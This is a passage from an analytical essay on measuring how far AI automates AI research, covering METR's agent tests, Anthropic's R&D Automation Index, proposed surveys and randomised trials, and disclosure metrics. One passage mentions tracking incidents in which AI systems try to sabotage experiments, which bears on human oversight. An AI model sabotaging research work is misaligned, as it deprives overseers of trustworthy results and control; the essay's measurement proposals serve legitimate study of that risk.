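METR tested agents working alone, whereas most researchers use AI as an assistant. A person who chose the promising ideas and left the tuning to an agent might do better than either alone. METR notes that people have sometimes done worse with AI than without it, and that a controlled comparison would be informative but hard to organise. The low horizons are consistent with METR's later judgement that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, because AI there mostly helped people instead of working alone.

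### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026 Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, a measure of how much of its own research AI was doing. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, which had divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated how far AI automates each one. The scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part, to AL5, where AI does everything from identifying a problem to deploying the solution. According to Mint, AI at AL3 "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

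Anthropic rated the work from internal records, including Slack messages. Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so roughly two thirds was at AL3. Anthropic did not find AL5 in any area it measured.

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. The records may also overstate AI's share, because agents leave a written trace of nearly everything they do, unlike researchers thinking about a problem. So much of the work is at AL3 that a slightly looser reading of "high-level prompt" could move a lot of it to AL4. Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks other developers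 could produce the same index, with third parties checking the results.

Even an accurate index would not measure productivity. Suppose the work Claude now leads used to take up 26% of researchers' time. If Claude needed no supervision, they would finish the same work in 74% of the time, an uplift of 1.35x. If supervising took half as long as doing the work, the uplift would be only 1.15x. If researchers have a weight of one third in total research effort and experiment compute is unaffected, even the higher figure would raise total effort by 11%.

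The true gain could be larger, because Claude also speeds up work it doesn't lead. It could be smaller if Claude is leading work that nobody would otherwise have bothered to do. Suppose a team carries on as before but also has Claude run extra experiments of little value, a third as many as the team already runs. Claude would then lead a quarter of the team's work while adding almost nothing to its progress. For the same reason, the 30,000 agents at work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time are not equivalent to 30,000 researchers.

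Speeding up one step may also just create a queue at the next. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more code. The index would rise if Claude led more of the coding, even if the extra code was waiting for review. Epoch AI suggests also tracking how much uplift researchers get on each task. Those figures, combined with the time each task used to take, would give a rough estimate of researchers' overall uplift.

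### Experiments with people, chips and AI models

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argued in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI that the debate about a software intelligence explosion needs experiments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest measuring σ by allocating labour and compute at random, which would remove an important bias. Companies normally give more chips to the teams with the most promising ideas, so comparing teams that have more chips with teams that have fewer would exaggerate the value of the chips.

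Varying the amount of AI labour instead of human labour would make the experiment cheaper, but the result might not apply to people. Teams in the same company also learn from each other, so if a team with few chips can use a better-equipped team's discoveries, the experiment will understate the effect of the additional chips.

The cheaper survey of research managers would ask about doubling the researchers, the compute or both. If λ is 0.5 and compute has a weight of two thirds, the correct answers for the immediate change in pace would be:

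| σ | Twice the researchers | Twice the compute | Twice both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.10x | 1.22x | 1.41x |
| 1 | 1.12x | 1.26x | 1.41x |
| 2.58 | 1.14x | 1.28x | 1.41x |

The last column depends only on λ, because doubling both inputs doubles research effort for any value of σ. The other two columns give information about σ and the weights. If the product of the gains from doubling each input alone is less than the gain from doubling both, σ is below 1.

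Since managers could hardly tell the rows apart, the survey would probably be more useful for estimating λ than σ. Some managers might know whether doubling resources would make progress 1.4 or 2 times as fast. Even a rough answer would help. If training compute supplied half of earlier progress, the research effort needed to explain Anthropic's 1.9x pace ranges from 2.8 to 14 times trend, depending on λ.

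The survey would also have to specify a period, because the boost from extra resources fades. Managers' answers about the next month would mostly reflect λ, while their answers about the next five years would also reflect β. Asking about both periods could help separate λ from β.

These methods would improve the estimate of AI's contribution but would not measure it. Cunningham and colleagues also want a randomised trial of the productivity gain from more capable AI. Some teams would use a newer AI model and others an older one, with equal staff and chips. Comparing the teams' productivity would show how much each ECI point adds to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues currently estimate this at 9%, based on a staff survey.

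Adjacent models would be too similar for a useful trial. Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so at the 15% threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, teams using it would get only 15% more done than teams using Opus 4.7. If teams' results typically vary by a factor of about 1.6 for other reasons (a standard deviation of 0.5 in logarithms), detecting a 15% difference with the usual 80% probability would take about 200 teams in each group.

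If the models were ten points apart, 15% per point would compound to a 4x gain, compared with 2.4x at 9% per point. About 14 teams in each group would be enough to distinguish the two rates. But half the teams would have to use an AI model roughly eight months out of date, which a company racing its competitors may not accept.

### What companies could disclose

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics for companies and outside researchers to track. They want to know how far AI has automated research and whether people can still oversee it, so their list includes incidents in which AI systems try to sabotage experiments. Cunningham and colleagues ask for data to estimate the equation of motion and the strength of AI feedback. The two lists overlap considerably:

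| Subject | Chan and colleagues | Cunningham and colleagues | What it would help to estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Headcount, seniority and spread of performance | Staff by seniority, with researchers separate from engineers | Growth in researchers |
| Compute | Division of compute among research activities | Spending on experiments and on inference by field, over time | Growth in experiment and inference compute |
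| Money | Compute as a share of research spending | Total research spending and a price index for it | Cost shares and growth in research effort |
| Efficiency | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed score | Training compute since 2024, and efficiency at several scales | Efficiency growth and scale-dependence |
| AI's role | Researchers' use of time, staff surveys and controlled trials | Share of technical advances produced by AI, and controlled trials | The AI multiplier |

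Chan and colleagues call compute's share of research spending the capital share and suggest that a rise could signal automation. Cheap chips could also raise it. If the company that spends $40 million on researchers and $60 million on experiment compute doubles its experiment compute and hires nobody, its capital share rises from 60% to 75% without any help from AI. If it instead spends the extra $60 million on running coding agents, the share also rises to 75%. Telling these cases apart requires the split between experiment and inference compute, which both papers request.

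Headcount is also an ambiguous measure. Chan and colleagues treat a fall in the number of researchers as a possible sign of automation, but the leading companies have kept hiring while their use of AI has grown rapidly. AI could therefore be contributing a lot even if headcount doesn't fall. Headcount is still useful for the accounting whether it rises or falls, because it is one of the inputs whose effect must be subtracted to isolate AI's contribution.

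Data on researchers' time would show where AI is changing the work. Chan and colleagues suggest collecting it with automatic time-tracking software, which would be more accurate than memory but raise privacy concerns. Suppose a researcher spends half her time coding and AI makes coding four times as fast. If she writes the same amount of code, coding falls to 20% of her time. If she writes four times as much code, the share stays at 50%, though she may be achieving more. An analyst therefore needs to know what the researchers produced as well as how they spent their time.

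Controlled trials come closer to measuring the AI multiplier. Chan and colleagues want to compare people working alone, AI working alone and people working with AI on the same research tasks. Comparing people with and without AI would show AI's total effect on those tasks, whereas comparing old and new models would show only the improvement between them. However, skilled researchers are expensive to recruit, and results are hard to compare from year to year when the participants' skills differ.

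Cunningham and colleagues also ask for figures on data spending, which the measure of research effort used here leaves out. They suggest that sales by outside suppliers such as Surge AI and Scale AI could give a partial estimate.

### Secrecy, gaming and cost

Some of the data would be commercially sensitive. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting for compute use and the capital share, possibly publishing only industry-wide totals. Publishing only totals would protect individual companies, but readers couldn't use them to explain an acceleration at one company. With only a few companies reporting, each could also subtract its own figures from the totals and learn something about the others.

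Publishing growth rates instead of levels might be a better compromise. A company could say that its experiment compute had tripled without revealing how many chips it owned or what it used them for.

Anthropic can apparently produce at least some of this data. It reported that in one week of July 2026, safety work used about 6% of its compute for AI research and about 12% of its compute for AI-driven research. To calculate the second figure, it must have separated compute for AI-driven research from the rest. Regular figures on how much compute AI-driven research uses would help fill the gap in data on research inference compute.

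Outsiders with confidential access can check figures that the public can't see, though Anthropic's redactions of METR's report show the limits of such access. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to its employees'. These evaluators could rate a random sample of work and compare their ratings with the index. Access can still depend on the company's cooperation. Globaia reports that Anthropic dropped a planned METR check of how it divides compute between safety and capabilities.

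Companies also have reasons to distort the numbers. A high automation figure can impress investors and customers, while a low one may help a company stay below a safety threshold. Chan and colleagues expect companies to volunteer strong benchmark results and withhold weak ones. Auditors can check total spending, but companies have more freedom in classifying it. For example, a test run before a final training run could count as experiment compute or training compute. Publishing the definitions and keeping them fixed would limit this freedom.

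Some of these measurements are far more burdensome than others. METR's six speedrun tests would have cost around $60,000 in total if each had used its full budget. Chan and colleagues consider headcount, compute use and the capital share relatively straightforward for companies to track, because this mostly means organising existing records. Randomised experiments on research teams would be much more burdensome, mainly because they would slow the teams' progress.

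A lottery for experiment compute could reduce that loss. Research managers already have to turn down requests for chips, and some of those decisions must be close. If they settled the closest ones at random, the company would give up little progress. It could then compare what the winners and losers achieved to estimate how much an additional chip contributes to research. That estimate would test whether compute should be weighted by its share of costs.
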